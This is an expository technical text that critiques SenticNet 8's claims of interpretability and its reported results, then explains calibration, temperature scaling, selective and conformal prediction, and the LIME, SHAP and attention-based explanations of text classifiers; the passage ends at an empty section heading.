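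Nobody could work out SenticNet 8's label for a new sentence by hand. With SenticNet 7, a person with the list of concepts and the grammatical rules could do most of that work. Adding a network for the final step therefore made the system less interpretable, at least in the sense that it is harder to follow from input to output. The makers' definition of interpretability doesn't reflect this loss because it covers only the step from words to primitives. Even that step is less transparent than before, because SenticNet 8 replaces a lookup in a fixed graph with a comparison of vectors that changes with every sentence.

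Rebuilding the substitution module from the paper would also take some guesswork. The printed training formula gives a smaller value when the correct primitive is far from the word, although the stated aim is to bring the two together. The 2023 paper prints the same formula. A minus sign is presumably missing, and the code must include it or the module would learn the wrong thing.

Emotions also have a different role. SenticNet 7 calculated polarity from them, but none of the equations SenticNet 8 uses to turn a sentence into a label includes an emotion value. The program does replace emojis with primitives that usually stand for emotions, and those replacements affect the label. For other words, it can presumably look up the emotions linked to a primitive, but the network can label the sentence without them. If it correctly labelled "She murdered that guitar solo" as positive but kept a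 primitive linked to fear and anger, the reasons given to the user would contradict the label.

The descriptions of who owns what don't enter those equations either. SenticNet's knowledge base represents what buying does, whereas for a language model, Cambria and colleagues object, "buy" is just a three-letter word with some statistical properties. But when the program puts BUY into a sentence, the encoder turns it into a vector like any other word.

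### Do the baselines lack all three properties?

If having the properties requires primitives and links to emotions, the baselines fail by definition. The broader tests give a different result.

One baseline is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023) describes it as a linear classifier that uses the 10,000 most common words in the training texts. The program multiplies each word's learned weight by its scaled count, adds up the results and chooses a label based on whether the total is above a threshold. A person can check this with a calculator, as with VADER, and the weighted words are a faithful explanation of the label. This baseline is more interpretable than SenticNet 8, but it doesn't give a probability because its total has no fixed scale.

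RoBERTa's calculations are opaque, but the version in the comparison ends in a sigmoid, which for two labels works like softmax and also produces a probability. If SenticNet 8's confidence score is its softmax probability, as seems likely, RoBERTa is just as trustworthy by the makers' definition. They report no calibration figure for either system, so there is no evidence about which is better calibrated.

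The SenticNet 8 paper calls ChatGPT untrustworthy because it is "only as good as its training data" and often lacks the common sense to resolve ambiguities. These worries are reasonable, but they are unrelated to whether an output has a confidence score, which is the criterion the paper uses elsewhere. They also apply to SenticNet 8, whose polarity classifier learned from 1.44 million tweets.

Later in the paper, Cambria and colleagues say they wouldn't trust a language model's answers, even correct ones, unless it understood language. To them, understanding means recovering what a speaker intends from what the speaker says, which they think nobody can learn from text alone. They say SenticNet 8's store of common sense puts it ahead of ChatGPT, but they don't claim it has the required level of understanding, so neither system is trustworthy by their standard.

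### Accuracy on 359 tweets

The polarity test used tweets that were either positive or negative. SenticNet 8 labelled 88.80% of them correctly, compared with 85.51% for ChatGPT, 85.07% for RoBERTa, 82.54% for the bag-of-words baseline and 79.41% for the baseline that averages pretrained word vectors.

The lead over ChatGPT is about 12 tweets out of only 359. A standard test for the difference between two percentages gives *z* ≈ 1.3, meaning two equally accurate systems would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five. That test treats the systems as if they had labelled different tweets. Comparing their answers tweet by tweet might be more decisive, but the paper includes only totals.

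The ChatGPT result is also dated. The baseline figures match, to the first decimal place, those of Amin and colleagues, who typed every question by hand into the version released on 30 January 2023. Their question offered "neutral" as an answer even though they had removed the neutral tweets, so any "neutral" answer presumably counted as a mistake. *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks* (2023) reported strong results for GPT-4 on sentiment the year before the SenticNet 8 paper came out.

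The comparison with RoBERTa may also be uneven. The baseline is the smaller of two versions, and Amin and colleagues describe training a small network on its output. Cambria and colleagues don't name SenticNet 8's encoder, but Zhang and colleagues used the larger RoBERTa in their system, which scored an average of 1.23 points higher than that model alone. That gain is a better guide to what substitutions can add, though it comes from synonyms rather than primitives.

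SenticNet 8 scored 99.34% on a third task, telling suicidal posts from others. The labels depend on whether a post came from one of two Reddit forums about suicide and depression or from one for teenagers. The result shows that the system can tell those forums apart, which is easier than assessing a person's risk.

### Personality scores that cannot all be right

The remaining task was to label speakers high or low on five personality traits from transcripts of 15-second videos. On openness, 333 of the 509 test speakers were high, so a program that always answered "high" would get 65.4% accuracy. SenticNet 8 got 67.91%. Accuracy is not very informative here, so the paper also reports average recall, which is the average of the percentages of high and low speakers labelled correctly. The program that always answers "high" labels 100% of high speakers and 0% of low speakers correctly, so its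 average recall is 50%.

SenticNet 8's printed average recall for openness is 78.27%. But its accuracy and the size of the two groups put a ceiling on that figure. An accuracy of 67.91% means about 346 correct answers. Average recall is highest if these include all 176 speakers in the smaller group, which leaves 170 correct out of 333 in the larger one. That gives 100% and 51%, or 75.5% on average. All five traits have the same problem:

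| Trait | High / low speakers | Accuracy | Highest possible average recall | Printed average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 333 / 176 | 67.91% | 75.5% | 78.27% |
| Conscientiousness | 286 / 223 | 65.97% | 69.7% | 79.92% |
| Extraversion | 214 / 295 | 63.19% | 68.2% | 72.76% |
| Agreeableness | 340 / 169 | 67.86% | 75.9% | 79.93% |
| Neuroticism | 274 / 235 | 64.53% | 67.1% | 77.54% |

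At least one of the printed numbers in each row must be wrong. We can't tell from the arithmetic which number is wrong or why. Perhaps the two measures come from different runs or different test sets. The polarity results, the suicide results and the baselines all pass the same check.

The error undermines the most impressive result in the paper. SenticNet 8 appears to beat the best baseline by nearly 23 points on average recall for openness, but it leads RoBERTa by less than two points on accuracy. RoBERTa has the higher accuracy for extraversion, at 66.09%. Until someone publishes corrected figures, there is little reason to think SenticNet 8 is much better than the baselines at judging personality.

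The second decimal places are unreliable too. ChatGPT's reported accuracy on the 496 suicide posts is 92.71%, but 460 correct answers would be 92.74% and 459 would be 92.54%. The error is too small to change the ranking.

### Limitations and later work

Cambria and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets were small because ChatGPT would answer only 25 to 35 questions an hour. They also had to describe by hand what each primitive does. They don't consider this a problem for sentiment analysis, because only primitives with a polarity need a description and each needs one only once. Other tasks would require an automatic method.

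There seems to be no SenticNet 9 and no published reply to the paper. The group has since described a much broader aim than showing which primitive replaced a word. Mao, Cambria and colleagues (2025) write in *Explicable Artificial Intelligence for Affective Computing* that explicability should combine technical transparency with cognitive science, the humanities and ethics.

Unchecked claims of interpretability are common in neurosymbolic research. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) reviewed 59 studies for five goals that advocates often promise, such as interpretability and learning from less data, and concluded that "we are not there yet". Only 20 of the studies reported interpretability, and 12 reported none of the five goals. The review relied on what each study reported about its own success, so even these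 counts are generous.

They also found that the way a system uses its symbols matters. Among studies that applied rules or logic explicitly, 48% mentioned interpretability. Among those that turned symbols into vectors before reasoning with them, as SenticNet 8 does in its final step, nearly a third met none of the goals. More than 80% of the studies provided no code or no details of the computers they used, which makes their claims hard to check. The SenticNet 8 knowledge base is available for download, but the paper doesn't mention any code for the network.

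A later survey had similar results for the wider field. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies into five classes by how well people could read both what passed between the neural and symbolic parts and how the system reached its decision. They put 74 in the lowest class and 110 in the next, where both are only partly readable. SenticNet 8 would probably belong with the 110, because a person can read the primitives but not the calculation that turns them into a label.

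## Fine-tuned transformers with calibrated confidence

A fine-tuned transformer used on its own outputs a label and a softmax probability without any reasons, whereas SenticNet 8 at least shows which primitive replaced a word. Transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are neural networks that use attention to build a vector for each word from the words around it. The standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa have about 110 million weights. Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on labelled examples of one task.

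A fine-tuned transformer with calibrated confidence is neither interpretable nor explainable. It can still be trustworthy in the narrow sense that its confidence scores match how often its labels are right. Anyone with enough labelled texts can check this without knowing how the network works.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% in one bin and 90–100% in the next. The tester then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this formula:

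ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *nₘ* is the number in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70%. It gets 51 of the 60 right, which is 85%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.10. It gets 28 of the 40 right, which is 70%, so that bin has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

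An ECE from a small test set is unreliable because a bin with few texts will show a gap by chance. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this effect for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *K* bins and *n* texts, the average squared gap is about *K*/(6*n*). For 10 bins and 100 texts that is 0.017, so a typical gap is about 13 percentage points even though the true error is zero. Fewer bins reduce the effect, but overconfidence and underconfidence can then cancel out inside a wide bin. When they tested four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, the result depended strongly on the number of bins.

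Their alternative sorts the texts by predicted probability instead of binning them, multiplies each text's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Chance errors tend to cancel out, leaving the errors that neighbours share.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also tested a simple correction called temperature scaling, which is now the standard one. It starts after training has finished:

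1. Run the network on labelled texts that it didn't see in training, and keep its raw score for each label.
2. Divide all the scores by a number *T*, the temperature, and turn the results into probabilities with softmax.
3. Try different values of *T* and keep the one with the smallest average penalty, using the same logarithmic penalty as in training.
4. Divide the scores for every new text by the same *T*.

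For example, a network might give "positive" a score of 3 and "negative" a score of 1. Softmax turns these into a probability of 88% for "positive". A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 73%. The label is still "positive", because dividing both scores by the same temperature doesn't change which is larger. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence.

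A single temperature can't correct every kind of error. In the example with 100 reviews, a temperature of about 1.7 would correct the 95% scores by lowering them to 85%, but it would also lower the 70% scores, which were already right, to 62%. The ECE would fall from 0.06 to about 0.03.

Temperature scaling changes only the confidence score. The network still calculates the same raw scores from the same weights and picks the same label. Someone who couldn't follow how it got from a review to "negative" before the correction still can't, and still gets no reasons. So a classifier can become more trustworthy without becoming any more interpretable or explainable. Desai and Durrett (2020) similarly note in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* that a network's mechanism may be uninterpretable, but calibrated scores at least indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

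Some researchers use these terms differently. Guo and colleagues call calibrated confidence important for interpretability, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) suggests that confidence scores would make a fact-checking classifier more transparent and interpretable. Temperature scaling reduced that classifier's ECE from 0.114 to 0.016. The calibrated scores help users judge how far to rely on a verdict, but they don't show how the network reached it.

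A classifier that is easier to interpret can be less well calibrated. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a fine-tuned transformer with a classifier that counts short sequences of words, much like the bag-of-words baseline for SenticNet 8. The transformer's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.041 and 0.096, depending on the amount of training data. The counting classifier's was 0.123 with 5% of the data and 0.159 with all of it. The transformer's scores were temperature-scaled, which may explain part of the difference.

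### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

Guo and colleagues noted that a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two labels, but by 2017 that was no longer true. Most of their tests used images, but four used text, with network designs that predate transformers. On sentences from film reviews, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.066 to 0.018. On news articles with 20 possible topics, the ECE fell from 0.080 to 0.041. On Reuters articles, it was already below 0.01, and temperature scaling didn't improve it.

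One explanation for overconfidence is that a network can keep lowering its training penalty by becoming more confident, even after it labels nearly all its training examples correctly. In one image test, further training reduced the share of wrong labels on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

Desai and Durrett ran the first detailed test of BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each network on three tasks, then tested it on new texts from the same source and on texts from a different one. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two texts mean the same thing, and which of four endings best continues a passage. These are RoBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs:

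| Task | Test texts | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? | Same source | 91.2% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Does it follow? | Other kinds of writing | 78.8% | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Same meaning? | Same source (Quora questions) | 91.1% | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Same meaning? | Tweets | 86.7% | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Best ending? | Same source | 82.5% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
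| Best ending? | Deliberately harder passages | 41.7% | 0.119 | 0.112 |

On the harder passages, RoBERTa's accuracy halved but its ECE rose by only 0.10. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's average confidence on these passages was at most 54%, which was a large drop but not enough to match its accuracy.

Temperature scaling barely helped on the harder passages because Desai and Durrett had chosen the temperature, 1.10, on the familiar ones. The best temperature for the harder passages would have been 2.77. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%, worked better and reduced the ECE on those passages to 0.021. But it raised the ECE on the familiar passages from 0.018 to 0.088, because the network's confidence was now too low.

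Recent studies have found larger errors. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two transformers to label social media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They used ten datasets in five languages:

| Test posts | ECE of the two transformers |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.129 and 0.134 |
| Same dataset, after temperature scaling | 0.047 and 0.052 |
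| Other datasets | 0.226 and 0.195 |
| Other datasets, temperature from the old dataset | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Other datasets, temperature from the new dataset | 0.059 for both |

A few labelled posts from the new source are therefore worth collecting, even if there are too few to train on.

It isn't clear why these errors are so much larger than those Desai and Durrett reported, though part of the reason may be that three of the emotion datasets had fewer than 1,500 training texts. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) found that a large RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.035 on film-review sentiment, with 67,000 training sentences, and 0.136 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, with 8,500. But in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the error didn't fall steadily as the training data grew. Calibration measured on one task doesn't reliably predict calibration on another.

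In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) tested sentiment classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa. He trained each on one of three sources: long film reviews by the public, short ones by critics, or Yelp reviews of businesses. Calibration generally got worse as he mixed in a larger share of reviews from another source. He also tried four correction methods designed for changed data. Overall, none beat Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling that also adds a constant to the score, but three did when the classifier moved from business reviews to film reviews, where the topics differ most.

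Calibration can also fail when the kinds of text stay the same but their proportions change. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose program sends a customer's message to a person if its confidence is below 90%. Complaints normally make up one in ten messages, but after a service outage they make up four in ten.

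If complaints and other messages keep their usual wording, the size of the effect follows from probability theory. The odds of a complaint were 1 to 9 and are now 4 to 6, which is six times higher. For a message that the program labels "not a complaint" with exactly 90% confidence, the odds that it is a complaint were also 1 to 9, so they rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The program still reports 90% confidence and doesn't send these messages to a person, but its label is now correct for only 60% of them.

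That effect is for a single borderline message, and most messages are further from the threshold. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 such changes on five datasets with a fine-tuned transformer and with Jev, a commercial model that needs no training on the task and returns a probability for each answer on a list. On average, the two models' calibration errors grew by amounts that differed by at most one percentage point. A program can partly correct for a new mix by estimating it from unlabelled texts, but for Jev, recalibrating on labelled texts worked far better.

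### What a low calibration error can hide

A classifier that labels every review "positive" with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half positive and half negative, but useless for telling the two apart. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that always reports the overall frequency of a label.

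For this reason, researchers often report the Brier score as well. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The constant classifier and a classifier that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time both have an ECE of zero, but the constant classifier has a Brier score of 0.25, while the other has a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

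Calibration is also an average over many texts. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 reviews. It labels 855 of the 900 plain reviews correctly (95%), but only 45 of the 100 sarcastic ones (45%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its accuracy on sarcastic reviews is half its stated confidence and lower than random guessing between two labels would achieve on average.

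In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect toxic comments on news sites. The model was well calibrated overall, but much less so on comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 20,000 test comments was 0.013, and the best temperature was 1, so temperature scaling made no difference. The ECE was 0.010 on the 18,217 comments that mentioned no identity group, but between 0.087 and 0.144 on those that mentioned white, black, gay or Jewish people.

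Part of that gap is probably due to chance. Surana's eight identity groups had only 83 to 566 comments each, and the smaller groups mostly had the larger errors, as Chatterjee and Barber's calculation would predict. The error rates are stronger evidence. The classifier's error rate was 20 percentage points higher on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no group. It gave "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91% probability of being toxic, although the dataset labeled it harmless.

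A stricter condition called multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of medical questions. If medicine is on the list, the scores must also be right on average for those questions. The condition does not guarantee calibration within groups that are not on the list.

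Calibration measured against single labels can also mislead when people disagree about the correct label. If 55 out of 100 readers call a lukewarm review positive, most datasets record it as positive. A classifier that labels many such reviews "positive" with 95% confidence will look well calibrated, even though nearly half the readers would disagree. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on pairs of sentences that 100 people had each judged. The temperature that best matched the spread of human answers was about two to three and a half times higher than the one chosen in the usual way from single labels.

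### Passing unsure cases to a person

The bank's rule is an example of selective prediction. The program keeps its label when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise hands the text to a person. Coverage is the share of texts whose labels it keeps, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. A higher threshold usually lowers both. In Surana's test, the classifier mislabelled 5.35% of all comments, but only 0.75% of the 70% it was most confident about.

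A threshold doesn't guarantee anything by itself, but there is a way to add a guarantee. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces it for deep networks to work by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. The user picks a maximum error rate, say 4%, and tries a threshold on labelled texts that the network hasn't seen. Suppose the program keeps 700 of them and gets 14 wrong, which is 2%. Because 700 texts are only a sample, the user calculates an upper limit for the true rate, which at 95% certainty is about 3.1%. That is below 4%, so the threshold is acceptable. (Trying many thresholds on the same texts requires a more cautious limit.)

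The method guarantees, with 95% probability over the choice of labelled texts, that at most 4% of the labels the program keeps will be wrong, provided that new texts come from the same source. It doesn't require calibrated scores, because it counts actual errors above the threshold. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a text classifier that was right over 90% of the time while its confidence stayed between 15% and 65%. The guarantee would hold even for this classifier, whose ECE was 0.515. Bad scores can still force the program to hand most texts to a person.

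Selective prediction depends on wrong labels getting lower confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling doesn't help with that. It leaves the texts in the same order of confidence, so the program makes the same errors at any given coverage (*Safety-Flag*, 2026).

The guarantee also applies to the kept labels as a whole, so the error rate for one group can be much higher than for the rest. On Surana's comments that mentioned white people, at least 14% of the kept labels were wrong, no matter how many comments the program passed on. These wrong labels had high confidence, so the threshold didn't catch them.

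Methods differ in which error rate they control, and two of these rates are easy to confuse. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a program releases a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers it releases. If a program answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 30 of them wrong, it releases a wrong answer on 3% of all questions, but 30% of the answers that users see are wrong.

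### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction keeps every text but may return more than one label for it. In an example from *mucAI at BAREC Shared Task 2025* (2025), a program that grades how hard Arabic texts are to read might return "Level 7, 8, 9, 10, or 11" instead of "Level 9".

*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) sets out the standard method for predicting a set of labels that contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. With 99 labelled texts that were not used to train the network, the method scores each text as 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct label. The threshold is the 90th-lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new text includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. A review with 55% for positive, 35% for neutral and 10% for negative gets the set "positive or neutral".

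The guarantee is that at least 90% of such sets will contain the true label, on average over new texts and over the choice of the 99. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) explains that this holds even if the network is not a correct model of the data. If the network is bad, the sets get larger. The old and new texts do have to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Applying a classifier to film reviews after calibrating it on business reviews breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

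Even when the 90% guarantee applies, one-label answers can be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose a program classifies 100 reviews as positive or negative, and returns both labels for 60 of them and one label for the other 40. The 60 two-label sets always contain the true label. If 90% of all the sets contain it, the ten failures are all among the 40 one-label answers, so only 75% of those are right. Anyone relying on single labels needs the selective guarantee instead.

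Prediction sets can also fail on rare labels. If 5% of messages are threats, a program can leave "threat" out of every set and still include the true label for 95% of messages. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) reports a milder version of this in a very small BERT that judged whether sentences were grammatical. Overall, the sets contained the true label only slightly less often than intended, but for one of the two classes they contained it far less often. A user can require the 90% to hold within each class, but *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) describes this as hard to achieve when many classes are rare and have few labelled examples.

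## Explaining a black-box classifier after the fact

Researchers can estimate why a fine-tuned transformer produced a given output, without examining its internals, by changing the text and recording how the output changes. This produces a list of words with scores. If the scores are faithful, the classifier becomes explainable, but the network's calculations are as hard to follow as before, so it is still not interpretable.

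### LIME

LIME stands in for the network with a formula that is simple enough to read but only has to work for texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the method, which takes five steps:

1. Make thousands of versions of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every version and record the probability it gives to the label.
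3. Give each version a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.
4. Choose a few words, say ten, and find the formula that best predicts the recorded probabilities. The formula is a constant plus a score for each of the chosen words that is present.
5. Show the user the words and their scores.

"Best" in step 4 means that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

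Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test posts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test accuracy had not revealed that the classifier relied on such clues. The researchers removed many of them from the training data and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy on the test posts fell to 88.6%, but the retrained classifier scored 69.0% on web pages about the two subjects, compared with 57.3% for the original.

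They also tested LIME on classifiers when they already knew which words each one used. They trained two simple kinds on product reviews and limited each to ten words per review. On average, LIME's list contained over 90% of the words the classifier had used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple classifiers, but a transformer combines words in much more complicated ways.

The scores can also change between runs because LIME removes words at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this, since versions of the text that differ greatly from the original get little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Running LIME twice on the same text is an easy way to check whether the scores change.

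### Shapley values

SHAP scores words using Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the classifier's score. The Shapley value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of words, S is a set of words that leaves out *i*, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are present. The sum covers every such set. In other words, the method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when word *i* arrives.

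Suppose a classifier gives the phrase "not bad" and its parts these scores for "positive":

| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 |

Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.1, while adding it after "bad" raises the score by 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.25. Adding "bad" first lowers the score by 0.4, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.3, so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the score for the full phrase and the score for no words.

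Deleting "bad" lowers the phrase's score from 0.7 to 0.4, even though the word's Shapley value is slightly negative. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding "bad" over all orders in which the words can be added, and in half of those orders "not" is still missing. It is therefore easy to misread the value as the effect of deleting "bad" from the full phrase.

LIME has the same problem. If it gives the four versions equal weight, its best formula is 0.325, plus 0.25 if "not" is present, minus 0.05 if "bad" is present. The word scores are the same, and the formula's prediction is wrong by 0.175 for every version. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly the formula fits and showing this to the user, which would be a useful warning here.

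Neither list shows that the two words work as a pair. The separate effects of "not" and "bad" are to lower the score by 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 0.5, but together the words raise it by 0.2. The pair adds 0.7 that neither word has alone, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that scores combinations directly. For the sentence "That was not bad", it gave a high score to "not" and "bad" together and low scores to each word without the other, while an ordinary method just marked both words as important.

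Calculating SHAP values exactly also takes a lot of computation. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets of words, so SHAP estimates the values for longer texts from a sample of subsets.

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their results cover methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as they do for "not bad", and the explanation of two models added together must be the sum of their separate explanations. Shapley values have both properties. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing on some ordinary questions, such as whether a small change to one input would raise or lower the output.

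These are worst-case results, so they don't mean every SHAP explanation is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, someone who wants to know what the classifier would do without the word "bad" can delete it and run the classifier again.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation without requiring thousands of altered texts, because the network has already calculated them and uses them to combine the words' vectors. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the largest weights are the ones responsible for the output. Most of their tests used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, with one layer of attention on top.

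They ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this with two other rankings. One was based on how much the output changed when a word was removed, and the other on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, τ was about 0.39 for gradients and 0.34 for word removal. Ignoring ties, 0.34 means the two rankings put 67% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1.

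Jain and Wallace then kept the network fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste". They found different weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. Even shuffling the weights typically changed that output by only 0.006.

They suggest this is because a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention. The vector for "was" may already contain information about "waste", so a high weight on "was" doesn't mean the word itself mattered. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on film sentences rose from about 0.39 to 0.69.

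Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking comparison convincing but rejected the experiment with altered weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, and no trained network had produced Jain and Wallace's alternatives. The full film reviews average 179 words, so there are about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and it isn't surprising that some other combination works. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that a text might have several valid explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them.

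In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to give every word the same weight. On news articles, its F1 score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention weights there can't explain much. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they put the recurrent network's trained attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the full film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. They also trained another network to make similar predictions with very different attention weights, and with those the simpler network scored only 0.700. But on notes about anaemia, those weights worked as well as the original ones.

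These results show that trained attention often picks out words that are useful for the task, but a faithful explanation requires showing that those words produced a particular output. The rankings are evidence against using attention as a faithful explanation, at least in recurrent networks.

The dispute over whether attention can explain a classifier's output is still open, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) called it "unlikely to be resolved soon". Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, rejected attention even for tasks where it agrees with other measures of importance, but they judged it by its effect on people's trust and reliance. The final version of *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024), published in July 2025, still calls explanations other than word scores "subject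 to extensive debate" and uses LIME instead. Transformers are harder to explain through attention because they have many layers of it. The standard BERT calculates 144 sets of attention weights for each text, and someone has to choose which to show.

SenticNet 8 uses attention to choose which words it might replace with primitives. The weights accurately explain that choice, but they don't explain the label in the same way. Jain and Wallace describe systems that pass only the selected words to the classifier, so those words must be responsible for the output. SenticNet 8 keeps the other words in the sentence, and its encoder mixes information between all of them. A version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test would replace randomly chosen words instead. If accuracy stayed the same, the attention weights would explain very little about why the system works.

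### Testing an explanation by deleting words

Researchers usually test word scores by deleting words one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and recording the classifier's probability for its original label after each deletion. If the explanation is faithful, this probability should fall faster than when words are deleted in random order. They often summarise the result as the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better.

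Deleting words one at a time can miss the ones that matter. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier gives it a positive score of 0.95. Removing either word lowers the score to 0.94, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Tested separately, each word seems nearly irrelevant, with an effect of 0.01, but each has a Shapley value of 0.225. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem with decision trees, where a method that removed one word at a time found far fewer of the truly important words than LIME did, because a single deletion often had no effect.

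The altered texts are also unlike the training data. "The film was a complete waste of time" might become "film was a of time", which has no clear correct score. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing words or the broken grammar. A network may even give a blank text a score of 0.8 because the training data contained none. LIME and SHAP also rely on texts with words removed, so their explanations can share the test's errors and still pass it.

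Replacing words with others avoids some of the broken grammar, but the result then depends on the replacements. Training a new classifier without the supposedly important words also avoids the problem, but it tests a different classifier from the one that gave the output.

### How calibration changes an explanation

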